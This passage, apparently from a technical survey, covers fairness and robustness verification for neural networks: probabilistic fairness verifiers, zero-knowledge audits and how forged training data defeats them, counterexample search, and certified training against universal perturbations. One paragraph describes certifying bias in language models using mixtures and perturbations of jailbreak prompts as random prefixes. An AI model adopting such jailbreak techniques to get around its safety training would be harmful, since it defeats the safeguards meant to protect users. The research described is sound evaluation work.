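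This last step requires the network to be fixed before anyone draws the sample. The perturbation v\* depends on the network, so if the developers used the test images to train the network or choose among several versions of it, then v\* also depends on the sample, and the second step of the proof fails.

### Approval rates in a model of the population

For group fairness, a verifier must bound two probabilities, the approval rate in each group. *FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) computes them from a population model, a small program that generates random applicants. The model might first choose an applicant's sex and then draw an income from a distribution that depends on sex. The approval rate is the total probability of the applicants the classifier approves. FairSquare fills the region of approved applicants with non-overlapping boxes and adds up their probabilities,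 which gives a lower bound on the approval rate. Doing the same for the applicants the classifier refuses gives an upper bound.

The lender's classifier approves men with incomes above $40,000 and women with incomes above $50,000. In this example, men's incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, women's are spread evenly between $0 and $80,000, and the permitted gap is 10 percentage points. The verifier repeatedly halves any range of incomes in which it cannot prove that everyone gets the same decision.

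| Halvings | Men approved | Women approved | Gap between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50–100% | 0–50% | 0–100 points |
| 2 | 50–75% | 25–50% | 0–50 points |
| 3 | 50–62.5% | 37.5% | 12.5–25 points |

After the first halving, the verifier can prove that the lender approves every man above $50,000 and refuses every woman below $40,000. After the third, only men between $37,500 and $50,000, who make up 12.5% of the men, remain undecided. The gap is then at least 12.5 points, which proves that the classifier violates the limit. The true rates are 60% and 37.5%, a gap of 22.5 points, but the verifier does not need to compute it exactly.

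Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) apply this idea to neural networks in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Their algorithm uses linear relaxation to decide whether the network gives the same answer throughout a box of inputs, and splits the boxes it cannot decide. On benchmarks from earlier work, it reduced solving times from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. Its bounds are guaranteed to hold for the given input distribution, with no probability of error. As with other verifiers that split the input domain, the number of boxes can grow quickly with the number of features.

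Sampling avoids that growth. An auditor who draws 1,000 men and 1,000 women from the population model can use Hoeffding's inequality to bound each approval rate to within 4.7 points, with 95% confidence that both bounds hold. This bounds the gap to within 9.4 points. If the observed rates were 60% and 37.5%, the true gap would be at least 13 points, enough to refute fairness. But if the true gap were 11 points, the auditor would need to know it to within one point, which takes about 88,000 people from each group. If the true gap equalled the limit, no sample would be large enough to settle whether the classifier is fair.

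The ordinary inequality limits the probability of error at only one sample size. An auditor who does not know the gap in advance may need to keep sampling until the answer is clear, and checking after every draw gives many chances to stop at a misleading moment. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) uses an inequality that holds at all sample sizes at once, so its tool, VeriFair, can stop as soon as the bounds settle the question. VeriFair only has to run the classifier, and it verified a recurrent neural network more than 100,000 times as large as any network that earlier fairness verifiers had handled. Its answer can be wrong, but the user can make the probability of error extremely small.

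*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) writes the classifier as a logical formula and uses stochastic satisfiability. An ordinary satisfiability solver looks for values that make a formula true. In the stochastic version, some variables are random, and the solver chooses the others to maximize the probability that the formula is true. If the solver chooses the group and the other features are random, it finds the group with the highest approval rate, and a related problem gives the group with the lowest. This works for compound groups, such as combinations of race and sex, without a separate analysis for each pair of groups.

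Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a high income and either low debts or a guarantor. Half of the men and 30% of the women have a high income. In both groups, half have low debts and 20% have a guarantor. If the features are independent, 60% of people have low debts or a guarantor, so the approval rates are 30% for men and 18% for women, a gap of 12 points. But if only people with low debts have guarantors, that 60% falls to 50%, the approval rates fall to 25% and 15%, and the gap falls to 10 points. The share of people with each feature is the same in both cases, so a model that ignores how the features are related can lead to the wrong verdict on fairness.

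An error in the population model affects all these methods, including those whose calculations are exact. If women's incomes in the earlier example range up to $70,000 instead of $80,000, the women's approval rate falls from 37.5% to 28.6%, and the gap grows by about nine points. A user can allow for such errors by assuming a limit on their size. If, within each group, the model's probability for any set of applicants is within 5 points of the true one, each approval rate is off by at most 5 points and the gap by at most 10. A certified gap of 3 points would guarantee a true gap of at most 13. But the user needs data about real applicants to justify the 5-point limit.

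### Average unfairness to individuals

Statistical guarantees are also possible for individual fairness. For each person, a verifier can bound how much the network's output could change if it evaluated a similar person instead. The average of these bounds over a random sample measures how unfair the network is to a typical person, and Hoeffding's inequality extends this result to the population the sample came from.

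Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, also account for changes in the population. They bound the average unfairness for the sample and for every distribution within a Wasserstein distance γ of it. The Wasserstein distance is how far people's features would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

For example, suppose a sample has two people, A and B, and the output could change by at most 0.02 for each of them. This bound rises by 0.8 for every unit that A's features move, and by 0.2 for every unit that B's move. If γ is 0.05, their features may move by a total of 0.1. In the worst case, only A's features move, which raises A's bound to 0.10 and leaves B's at 0.02. The average change in the output is therefore at most 0.06 for every distribution within distance γ of the sample.

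Wicker and colleagues use a convex approximation to compute such bounds efficiently. They certified networks several orders of magnitude larger than those in earlier work on individual fairness. They also found in tests that the bounds held under real changes in a population.

For the guarantee to cover the population the sample came from, γ must be at least the distance between the two. This distance shrinks slowly as the sample grows if people have many features. With ten continuous features, halving it typically takes about 1,000 times as many people. It may therefore be more practical to use γ for a plausible change in the population and account for sampling error separately. Either way, a low average can hide severe unfairness to a few people. An average change of 0.06 could mean a change of 0.6 for one person in ten and none for the rest.

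### Bias in language models

Language models are much too large for verifiers that bound every neuron, but sampling requires only their responses. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability that a model responds without bias to a random set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. For example, the prompts might ask for career advice in the same words, once for a woman and once for a man. An automatic detector compares the responses and checks them for bias.

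The randomness comes from a prefix placed before the prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues use three kinds of prefix: random sequences of tokens, mixtures of known "jailbreaks" (instructions written to get around a model's safety training), and small changes to a jailbreak's internal numerical representation. Every prompt in a set gets the same prefix, so the prefix alone cannot cause differences between the responses.

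Each random prefix gives one yes-or-no result, so the bounds follow from the binomial distribution. If the responses are unbiased for 45 of 50 random prefixes, the probability of an unbiased result is between 78% and 97%, with 95% confidence. Even if all 50 results were unbiased, the lower bound would be only 93%. Chaudhary and colleagues obtained informative bounds for leading models of the time and found that prefixes that take little computation to generate could expose bias in the models' responses.

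The bounds apply to the chosen distribution of prefixes, which differs from how most people write to a chatbot. A model with a low probability of unbiased responses to jailbreaks may show much less bias to ordinary users. The bounds also cover only the bias that the detector recognises, even if it misses half of the biased responses. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, some apparent differences between groups may be due to chance.

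### Who supplies the reference data

A bank that doesn't want to show an auditor its network can use cryptography to prove that the network has some property. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the network's weights without revealing them. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the hidden network has the property and reveals nothing else. For group fairness, the property is usually that the gap between the groups' approval rates on an audit dataset is below some limit.

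Such a proof can be flawless and still mislead, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. If the bank knows the audit dataset before it commits to a model, it can train a model to be fair on that dataset and nowhere else. Luck and colleagues did this with decision trees by forging the training data:

1. They put the people from the audit dataset into the training data with random decisions, so that both groups had about the same approval rate.
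2. Around each of these people they added slightly altered copies, whose decisions depended only on sex.
3. They trained the tree in the normal way until it fitted all the training data.

The tree learned the random decisions for the people in the audit and decided by sex for almost everyone else. On three datasets, the gap was close to 0 in the audit and close to 100 percentage points for other people from the same dataset. A similar attack on audits of accuracy produced models with over 99% accuracy in the audit and under 30% on new data. The attacks also worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit data, and preliminary experiments suggest they extend to neural networks.

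Requiring a proof that the bank trained the model correctly would not help, because the bank did train it correctly, but on forged data. Comparing the training data with the audit data statistically would not help either. Luck and colleagues added more copies of the audit data to the training data, which made the two similar enough to pass Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages. They examined nine published schemes for cryptographic audits of accuracy, fairness or privacy and found six at least partly vulnerable, some because they allow public audit datasets.

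Choosing the fairest-looking of many models can mislead an auditor even if nothing is forged. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that models with similar accuracy can differ markedly in fairness, which gives a developer a reason to compare many of them. Suppose a bank trains 100 networks, each with a true gap of 10 points between men and women, and measures the gaps on 500 men and 500 women. Chance changes each measured gap by about 3 points. If these errors were independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would be around 2 points. If the bank submits that network for an audit on the same 1,000 people, the network will pass, although it is no fairer than the others.

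The remedy is for the bank to commit to its model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample. The sample is then independent of the model, as the theorem on universal perturbations also requires. Luck and colleagues prove that this order makes the audit secure, apart from a small probability of error. In an audit of accuracy with 10,000 people, a model whose error rate exceeds the limit by more than a margin of 4 points has a probability below 0.1% of passing. With 40,000 people, the margin is 2 points. A gap between two groups is harder to measure because both rates are uncertain. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the gap to within 2 points with the same probability of error takes about 41,000 people in each group.

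The auditor also needs a new sample for each audit if the provider sees the data during the process. This can be difficult because often only the bank has records of its real applicants. If the bank selects the sample, it can mislead the auditor without changing any decisions. Suppose it approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. It can hand over the records of 40 approved and 40 refused applicants from each group, so that the approval rate in the sample is 50% for both.

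### A certificate for each applicant

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) avoids reference data by giving each applicant a separate certificate. With its decision, the bank sends a number ε and a zero-knowledge proof. The decision would stay the same for any value of the protected attribute, as long as the other features moved by a total distance of at most ε. The commitment guarantees that the bank uses the same network for everyone. Luck and colleagues classify *FairProof* as resilient to forged data because there is no audit dataset for the bank to fit.

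A ReLU network divides the input space into regions with flat sides, and within each region it is affine. For each value of the protected attribute, FairProof starts in the applicant's region and examines the sides in order of distance until it reaches one that lies on the decision boundary. The certificate, ε, is the smallest of these distances. If the boundary is 0.30 away when the applicant's sex is "male" and 0.12 away when it is "female", ε is 0.12. To reduce the computation needed for the cryptographic proof, FairProof measures the distance to the plane that contains each side rather than to the side itself. This can only make ε smaller, so the certificate remains sound.

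The smallest distance is meaningful only if the decision is the same for every value of the attribute. A network that approves every man and refuses every woman has no decision boundary within either group, so both distances are infinite. The main algorithm, as printed, compares the distances but not the decisions. An implementation must also check that the decisions agree and set ε to 0 if they do not.

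A large ε is informative, but a small ε does not prove discrimination, because it could mean either that the attribute matters or that the case was close to the decision boundary. For example, if a network ignores sex and approves everyone with an income above $50,000, an applicant with $50,100 still gets a small ε.

The cryptography also takes a lot of computation. Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers and at most ten hidden neurons. On German Credit, producing a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average, and the certificate was 43.5 kilobytes. Checking a certificate took only seconds. Before deployment, the bank must also process every region of the network, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) handles much larger models by proving new bounds on fairness, using quantities such as the spectral norm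 of a matrix, which limits how much a layer can magnify a difference between inputs. Zhang and Dong produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

Each FairProof certificate covers only the person who receives it, but an auditor can use a random sample of certificates to make a claim about the whole population. Suppose the bank commits to its network, the auditor then draws 1,000 applicants at random, and 950 of them receive an ε of at least 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the auditor can say with 90% confidence that at least 91.6% of the population would receive an ε of at least 0.1.

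## Searching for counterexamples, and how attacks compare with proofs

A relational property fails if even one pair or tuple of inputs violates it. Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by running the network on those inputs, so it does not matter whether the search that found them was sound. But unless a search covers every case, failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the property holds.

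### Tests that compare an input with an altered copy

Metamorphic testing can check a relational property even when the right answer for an input is unknown. It runs the program on an input and on an altered copy, then compares the two outputs. Christakis and colleagues built a tool that does this for any k-safety property. The user writes the property in a small language called Nomos. The tool then repeatedly draws an input, alters it as the property specifies, discards the result if it violates the precondition, runs the model and checks the postcondition. It only needs the model's outputs, so it also works on decision trees and on programs that play games.

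Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for models in five domains: tabular data, images, speech, text and game playing. They ran 5,000 tests per property and repeated this ten times with different random choices. They found violations of 24 properties. The table gives one example for each dataset.

| Model | Requirement | Average violations in 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | More misdemeanours must not lower the predicted risk | 620 |
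| German Credit | A worse credit history must not make approval more likely | 78 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | If the blurred image gets the correct class, so must the sharp one | 22 |
| Spoken commands | If the noisy recording gets the correct class, so must the clean one | 14 |
| Hotel reviews | Extra negative comments must not make the verdict more positive | 795 |
| Spacecraft landing | Lower ground must not reduce the number of successful landings | 125 |

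Testing a property on a neural classifier took between 5 and 20 minutes, and on the landing program up to four hours.

The number of violations found depends heavily on where the tests start. Many of the properties come in mirror-image pairs. For example, one property requires that the predicted risk not fall when the number of misdemeanours rises, and its partner requires that the risk not rise when the number falls. Swapping the two inputs turns any violation of one into a violation of the other. Yet for the same COMPAS network, the tests found an average of 620 violations of the first and 4 of the second. The tests start from real defendants, so adding offences probably produces unusual profiles about which the network learned little, while removing offences produces ordinary ones.

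For felonies, the tests that added offences found an average of 43 violations, and the tests that removed them found none in any of the ten repetitions. The second property is the mirror image of the first, so it is also false, although 50,000 tests did not reveal it. The same happened with a property about violent reoffending. Christakis and colleagues suggest that the training data were enough to make these two undetected properties hold, but the violations of their mirror images rule this out. At least 26 of the 30 properties therefore fail, not 24. The other four involve features that almost never affect the models' answers.

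### Following paths through two copies of a network

Random tests can miss violations that occur only in a small part of the domain. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) use a more systematic search in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*. Concolic testing runs a program on a concrete input and records, as formulas, the conditions that decided which branches the program took. A solver then looks for an input that reverses one of these conditions, so that the next run takes a different path. In a ReLU network, the conditions are the signs of the inputs to the ReLUs.

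Their tool, PyFair, applies this to a product network that compares two people who differ only in protected attributes. In a small example, x and x′ are the two people's values for the protected attribute, and y is their shared feature. The search starts with x = 0, y = 5 and x′ = 0. The first hidden neuron computes x − y, which is −5, so its ReLU is inactive. PyFair records this condition and continues through both copies of the network. The solver then returns x = 1, y = 0 and x′ = 2, which makes that neuron active, but the two people still get the same class. In the seventh round, the solver returns x = 1, y = 2 and x′ = 0. The network puts the inputs (1, 2) and (0, 2) in different classes, and the search ends.

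Huang and colleagues first tested PyCT, the existing tool on which PyFair builds. PyCT starts from a real person and varies only that person's protected attribute. On the 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan had collected to test Fairify, PyCT found violations in 23, compared with 19 for Fairify. The comparison favours PyCT, because Fairify had 30 minutes per network and PyCT took ten hours on one network where it found a violation. On a German Credit network, PyCT checked 1,500 people and found no violation, although Fairify found one.

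With several protected attributes at once, PyFair found violations in 15 of 17 networks. The other two were German Credit networks with age and sex protected. Kim and colleagues had already found pairs that differ only in age in every German Credit network of this collection, so PyFair presumably missed violations in both.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how often violations occur by drawing people from the dataset and changing the protected attribute at random. They checked 100 people in each of 100 rounds. The estimated rate was 0% for four of the bank marketing networks, yet PyCT found violations in all four. For one of them, it explored paths from 590 people before finding a violation. If the draws were independent, finding no violations in 10,000 checks shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%, but cannot show that it is zero.

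### Violations that remain after retraining

Developers can use counterexamples to retrain a network. Huang and colleagues examined an income classifier and three retrained versions of it. Two earlier methods, ADF and EIDIG, had generated many violating inputs for the original network. A random 5% of these inputs were relabelled by majority vote and added to the training data.

| Network | Estimated rate of violations | PyFair's time to find one |
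|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.33% | 8.5 hours |
| Retrained with ADF | 2.61% | 6.8 hours |
| Retrained with EIDIG, first variant | 1.00% | 4.4 hours |
| Retrained with EIDIG, second variant | 1.24% | 6.1 hours |

Retraining lowered the rate considerably, but PyFair still found a violation in every version. This is not very surprising, because a rate of 1% means that random checks had already found violations. At that rate, random sampling finds one after about 100 people on average, whereas PyFair took hours. Path exploration is more useful when violations are too rare for sampling to find.

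If PyFair explores every path and finds no violation, it has proved the network fair, provided that its formulas describe the network exactly. Huang and colleagues tested this on the five German Credit networks after setting all weights on the protected attribute to zero, so that it could not affect the decision. PyFair proved two of the five fair within the 30-minute limit, one of them with two seconds left. It ran out of time on the other three, although inspecting the zero weights is enough to show that they are fair.

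### Many outcomes for one person

A violating pair shows that the protected attribute can matter, but not how much. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures severity by counting outcomes. The method runs the network on a person with every combination of protected attributes, keeping the other features fixed, and sorts the resulting probabilities into 20 intervals of width 0.05. If the probabilities fall into k different intervals, the network is k-discriminant for that person.

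Suppose an applicant's probability of approval is 0.12, 0.33, 0.38 or 0.81, depending only on race. These probabilities fall into four intervals, so k is 4. The decision can stay the same when k is low, since 0.12 and 0.33 both lead to a refusal if the bank approves applicants above 0.5. But only ten intervals lie below 0.5, so a k of 11 or more guarantees that some combinations lead to opposite decisions.

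Proving an upper limit on k requires k + 1 copies of the network, which quickly becomes too slow. The tool, HyFair, therefore uses a mixed-integer program with two copies to find one violating pair, then searches for a higher k by simulated annealing. This method always accepts a better candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it escape points that no small change improves. When the search stalls, the solver supplies a new starting point.

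Akash and colleagues gave each search four hours and averaged ten repetitions. On the 12 networks that predict income from the Adult data, the average maximum k was between 16.5 and 20. On six of them it was 20, so the search found people whose predicted probability could range from the lowest interval to the highest, depending only on protected attributes. On six bank marketing networks, the maximum was between 6 and 9. Few violations reach the maximum. In one Adult network, the search found an average of 2,245 violations, and about four of them reached the maximum of 19. A plain random walk came within about one interval of the same maximum on every network, so the annealing added little.

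Some of these people may be impossible, because changing only the sex of a married man can produce a woman whose recorded relationship is "husband". Akash and colleagues use rules of thumb to exclude such cases, but acknowledge that unrealistic ones may remain.

They left out two other bank marketing networks, BM4 and BM7, because HyFair's solver found no violating pair, which they treated as a proof of fairness. But in their own results, Fairify and PyCT both found violations in both networks. In BM7, Fairify's violations reached an average of about five intervals, so the probabilities differed by far more than the tolerance of 0.05. HyFair's solver stops after 100 seconds, so it may have run out of time.

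Retraining on the violations often reduced their number without reducing their severity. In one bank marketing network, the search found 264 violations after retraining, down from 1,608, but the maximum k rose from 6 to 9. Across the 18 networks, the maximum rose in six, fell in four and stayed the same in eight. Leaving the network unchanged and refusing to answer in regions where k had been high usually worked better. Akash and colleagues described these regions with decision-tree rules that combine conditions on features such as working hours and marital status.

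### Universal attacks and certified accuracy

An attack with a universal perturbation is also a search for a counterexample. The accuracy under the perturbation it finds is an upper limit on the worst-case universal accuracy, since another perturbation may do more damage, while a certified accuracy is a lower limit. If an attack lowers the accuracy on a set of images below the certified accuracy for that set, the verifier must be wrong, so attacks are a useful check on verifiers.

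Zeng and colleagues, whose method combines linear bounds with a mixed-integer program, compared its results with three attacks:

- DF-UAP lowers the score of the correct class relative to its strongest rival.
- Cos-UAP makes the scores point in a different direction from the original ones.
- Adv-UAP first computes a separate adversarial example for each image, then builds the shared perturbation.

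They applied all three attacks to networks trained in six ways. Adversarial training uses perturbed images, with either a separate perturbation for each image or a universal one. Interval-bound training optimises a provable bound directly. The table gives the certified accuracy and the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks, for two limits on how much each pixel can change.

| Training | Certified, 16/255 | Attacked, 16/255 | Certified, 80/255 | Attacked, 80/255 |
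|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.33% | 98.62% | 0% | 26.46% |
| Adversarial, separate perturbations (FGSM) | 27.33% | 98.87% | 0% | 79.22% |
| Adversarial, separate perturbations (PGD) | 30.67% | 98.82% | 0% | 95.13% |
| Adversarial, universal (FGSM) | 24.00% | 98.82% | 0% | 96.68% |
| Adversarial, universal (PGD) | 28.99% | 98.89% | 0% | 97.50% |
| Interval bounds | 95.66% | 98.59% | 40.67% | 94.83% |

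Zeng and colleagues label these networks as CIFAR-10 classifiers, but this is probably a mistake, because the figures look like results for MNIST. Without any attack, the six networks at 16/255 have accuracies between 98.6% and 99.0%. That is very high for CIFAR-10, especially since interval-bound training usually lowers accuracy a lot. Xu and Singh report a clean accuracy of 48.9% for interval-bound training on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, and 98.8% on MNIST at a limit of 0.1, or about 26/255. The table also fits poorly with another result from Zeng and colleagues, who certified 0% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of the same design at only 3/255. The figures still illustrate how attacks and proofs compare, but they are not reliable evidence about CIFAR-10.

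At 16/255, the strongest attack lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by only 0.41 points, from 99.03% to 98.62%, while the certified accuracy is 0.33%. The true worst-case accuracy lies between 0.33% and 98.62%, a range too wide to be of much use. For the network with interval-bound training, the range is only three points wide. These ranges are approximate because the certified figures come from sets of 100 images and the attacks apparently used more. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy under attack, so much of the difference in certified accuracy may reflect how easy each network is to verify.

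A wide gap can come from a loose proof, a weak attack or both. At 80/255, DF-UAP and Adv-UAP left the accuracy of the first adversarially trained network in the table at about 98%, but Cos-UAP reduced it to 79%. Tests with only the first two attacks would have made the network seem almost immune. The strongest attack depends on the network, since DF-UAP did the most damage on the ordinary one.

At this limit, the networks also rank differently by accuracy under attack than by certified accuracy. The network trained with universal adversarial training (PGD) has the highest accuracy under attack, 97.5%, but a certified accuracy of 0%. The network with interval-bound training is slightly less accurate under attack, but it is the only one with a certified accuracy above 0%. A certified accuracy of 0% means only that the linear bounds could not rule out a perturbation that fools the network on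 every image.

The verifier's output can help show where its bounds are loose. The mixed-integer program returns the perturbation for which its bounds certify the fewest images, and running the network with that perturbation gives another upper limit on the worst-case accuracy. If the network makes as many errors as the bounds allow, the certified accuracy is exact. If it makes fewer, the bounds are loose at that perturbation, though a different one may still cause more errors. In the two-input example from Banerjee and colleagues, where ties count as correct, the certified accuracy is 0%, this check gives 100%, and the true worst case is 50%.

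## Training and repairing networks so that a proof succeeds

A verifier can fail on a network that withstands strong attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10, in which each image has its own perturbation of at most 8/255 and the attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard collection. The researchers first used adversarial training, which searches for a bad perturbation of each training image and trains the network on the perturbed image. This network was then the "teacher" of a second network with the same design, whose training also included a provable bound.

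| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (adversarial training) | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Student (with a provable bound) | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teacher's certified accuracy of zero comes from only ten images, none of which α,β-CROWN could prove robust in 1,000 seconds. Still, the student's true worst-case accuracy lies in a range less than one percentage point wide, while the teacher's could be almost anything up to 42%. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the perturbations that the search finds, but doesn't train it to keep a verifier's bounds tight.

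Training the student so that proofs succeed lowers its standard accuracy (its accuracy without any perturbation) by almost 20 points. The size of the drop depends on the perturbation limit and the task. It was about 9 points at a limit of 2/255, and less than one point on MNIST.

### Training on a provable bound

Training reduces a loss, a number that is small when the correct class has large margins. For robustness, we want to reduce the highest loss in the box around each image, but computing it exactly takes too long. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss at the worst perturbation it can find, which is a lower bound on that maximum, while certified training reduces an upper bound.

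The usual upper bound comes from interval bound propagation. It computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer, as if those neurons varied independently. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's small network, z₁ and z₂ each lie between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives z₁ + 3z₂ an upper limit of 8. No input reaches 8, because z₁ and z₂ cannot both be 2, and linear relaxation gave a limit of 7. At the last layer, the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of rival j gives a lower bound mⱼ on that margin. The training loss is then

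ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ)),

which is at least as high as the loss anywhere in the box. Training adjusts the weights to reduce it, so the network learns to have narrow ranges as well as correct answers.

Training with linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with intervals, even though the relaxations give tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier research, that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to optimise. But intervals overestimate the worst-case loss, so the network loses more accuracy than necessary. SABR, a widely used method, therefore finds an adversarial example first and computes intervals only for a small box around it. The result is no longer an upper bound on the loss in the full box, but the final certificate is still sound because a verifier checks the finished network.

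Progress at larger limits has been slow. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of plain interval training is 35.28%, only about half a percentage point below the student's. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods equally thoroughly and found that the methods performed about equally well at this limit. They argue that comparing a single version of each method is misleading, because each can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They also criticise the common practice of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, the results were worse in every case.

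### Moving the maximum outside the average

The training objective changes when the attacker must use one perturbation for all inputs. For tailored perturbations, training minimises

the average over inputs x of [the maximum over v of the loss at x + v].

For a shared perturbation, it minimises

the maximum over v of [the average over inputs x of the loss at x + v].

In the two-input example from Banerjee and colleagues, let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The network misclassifies each input under a perturbation tailored to it, so the first objective is 1. No single perturbation makes the network misclassify both inputs, so the second is ½. Training on the first objective would penalise the network for a combination of errors that the attacker cannot cause.

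The second objective is harder to compute because it requires one search over all the training data, repeated whenever the weights change, while the first splits into a separate search for each input. Early defences avoided this by preparing a collection of universal perturbations and training the network on them. According to *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018), this helped only slightly, probably because the network adapted to that particular collection.

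Their alternative divides each training batch into groups and searches for one perturbation per group. Groups of one image give ordinary adversarial training. Merging two groups forces their images to share a perturbation, so the worst average loss cannot rise, and it moves closer to the loss under a universal perturbation. The search also needs a cap on the loss, because without one it could raise the average more by making the network extremely confident in a wrong answer on one image than by fooling several images. Mummadi and colleagues therefore stop counting increases in an image's loss once the probability of the correct class falls below 0.2.

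On CIFAR-10, the original network had an accuracy of 93.25%, but a universal perturbation fooled it on 75% of images by changing pixels by at most 14.9 of 255 brightness steps. After training with groups of 64, the smallest such perturbation found needed 44.1 steps, and accuracy was still about 90%. Ordinary adversarial training did nearly as well, since the smallest perturbation found was only about 5 steps lower at the same accuracy. These figures come from attacks, so smaller perturbations might also work.

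Universal adversarial training, which other researchers developed at about the same time, keeps a single perturbation throughout training and alternates between updating it and updating the network's weights. A later class-wise version keeps one perturbation for each class, because universal perturbations harm some classes more than others.

### Training each image on the others' perturbations

CITRUS, by Xu and Singh, was the first certified training method for universal perturbations. It is based on k-common perturbations, each of which fools the network on at least k inputs. If the worst universal perturbation fools κ inputs, it is a k-common perturbation for every k up to κ. Letting the attacker choose a different k-common perturbation for each input can then only raise the average loss, which gives an upper bound on the loss we want to reduce. A smaller k admits more perturbations, so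 the bound is tightest at k = κ and loosest at k = 1.

For example, suppose that among three images, A, B and C, perturbation p causes an error only on A, q causes errors only on B and C, and no other perturbation causes any. If the loss counts errors, the worst universal perturbation is q, with an average loss of 2/3. With k = 2, only q qualifies, and the bound is also 2/3. With k = 1, p qualifies too, so the attacker can cause an error on every image and the bound rises to 1.

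Nobody knows κ during training, so Xu and Singh use k = 2, which is valid whenever the worst perturbation fools at least two inputs. Finding all perturbations that fool two images would take too long, but there is a simple way around this. If a perturbation fools at least two images in a batch, it fools at least one image other than A. When training on A, it is therefore enough to consider the perturbations that fool the other images. This gives the following procedure for a batch of five:

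1. Search for a perturbation that fools each image.
2. Add each perturbation to the other four images, but not to the image it came from.
3. Put a small box around each of the 20 resulting images and compute its interval loss.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

In the example, the search finds the perturbation p for A and q for B and C. Training then tests A only with q, which does not cause a misclassification, so the network can remain vulnerable to p. Training tests B with the q found for C, and C with the q found for B, so it penalises their shared weakness to q.

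Xu and Singh tested the effect of also training the network on each image with its own perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, standard accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%.

The certificate comes from running RACoon on the finished network, because the procedure itself does not prove anything. The small boxes cover only part of the perturbations that fool the other images, and a perturbation that fools many images in the dataset may fool only one in a particular batch of five. In the next table, "certified accuracy" is RACoon's average result over batches of five test images.

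| Training method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, tailored perturbations | 87.25% | 0% |
| Universal adversarial | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Class-wise universal adversarial | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| Interval bounds | 48.94% | 39.05% |
| SABR | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

(The paper's introduction gives CITRUS a certified accuracy of 35.62%. That number is its standard accuracy on another dataset, TinyImageNet, so it is probably a copying error.)

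CITRUS gains almost 11 points of standard accuracy over SABR and loses 1.7 points of certified accuracy. Whether that is an improvement depends on how likely an attack is. At 2/255, CITRUS has both the highest standard accuracy (83.45%) and the highest certified accuracy (66.98%). It has the highest certified accuracy in three of five combinations of dataset and limit. Kaulen and colleagues' objection applies here too, since a version of SABR tuned for standard accuracy might narrow the gap.

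Training a network so that a proof succeeds still lowers its accuracy considerably. On unperturbed images, CITRUS is over 30 points less accurate than class-wise universal adversarial training. The class-wise method has a certified accuracy of only 1.51%, but this does not mean that any universal perturbation actually defeats it. A user who needs only resistance to known attacks might reasonably prefer it.

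CITRUS also takes longer to train, at about 20 hours for 8/255 compared with four for SABR on the same computer. Larger batches raise certified accuracy, but the gain soon levels off, and training time grows with the square of the batch size.

Xu and Singh warn that a network trained this way could give users a false sense of security if an attacker can tailor a perturbation to each input. Experiments by Mummadi and colleagues on street scenes suggest that the concern is justified. They attacked networks that label every pixel of an image, trying to make them output a chosen false scene. The universal perturbation needed for this was 62.5 steps in size after ordinary adversarial training and 111.7 after training on shared perturbations, but the size of the tailored perturbation needed fell from 11 steps to 5.9. Networks trained on shared perturbations can still have some robustness to tailored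 ones. In experiments by Suresh and colleagues, a verifier that treats images separately proved 73% of the correctly classified images robust for an MNIST network trained with CITRUS.

### Starting from a fair network

CertiFair adds a fairness penalty to training and then verifies the trained network. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to make this verification unnecessary by starting with a provably fair network and keeping it fair at every training step. They target dependency fairness over the whole input domain.

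A network that gives everyone the same answer is fair, and a network with random weights very close to zero comes close to doing this. Zhang and Sun created such a network as a starting point for each of six datasets and checked it with Fairify. Fairify had not proved any of its 25 ordinarily trained networks fair, but it proved all six starting networks fair, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each.

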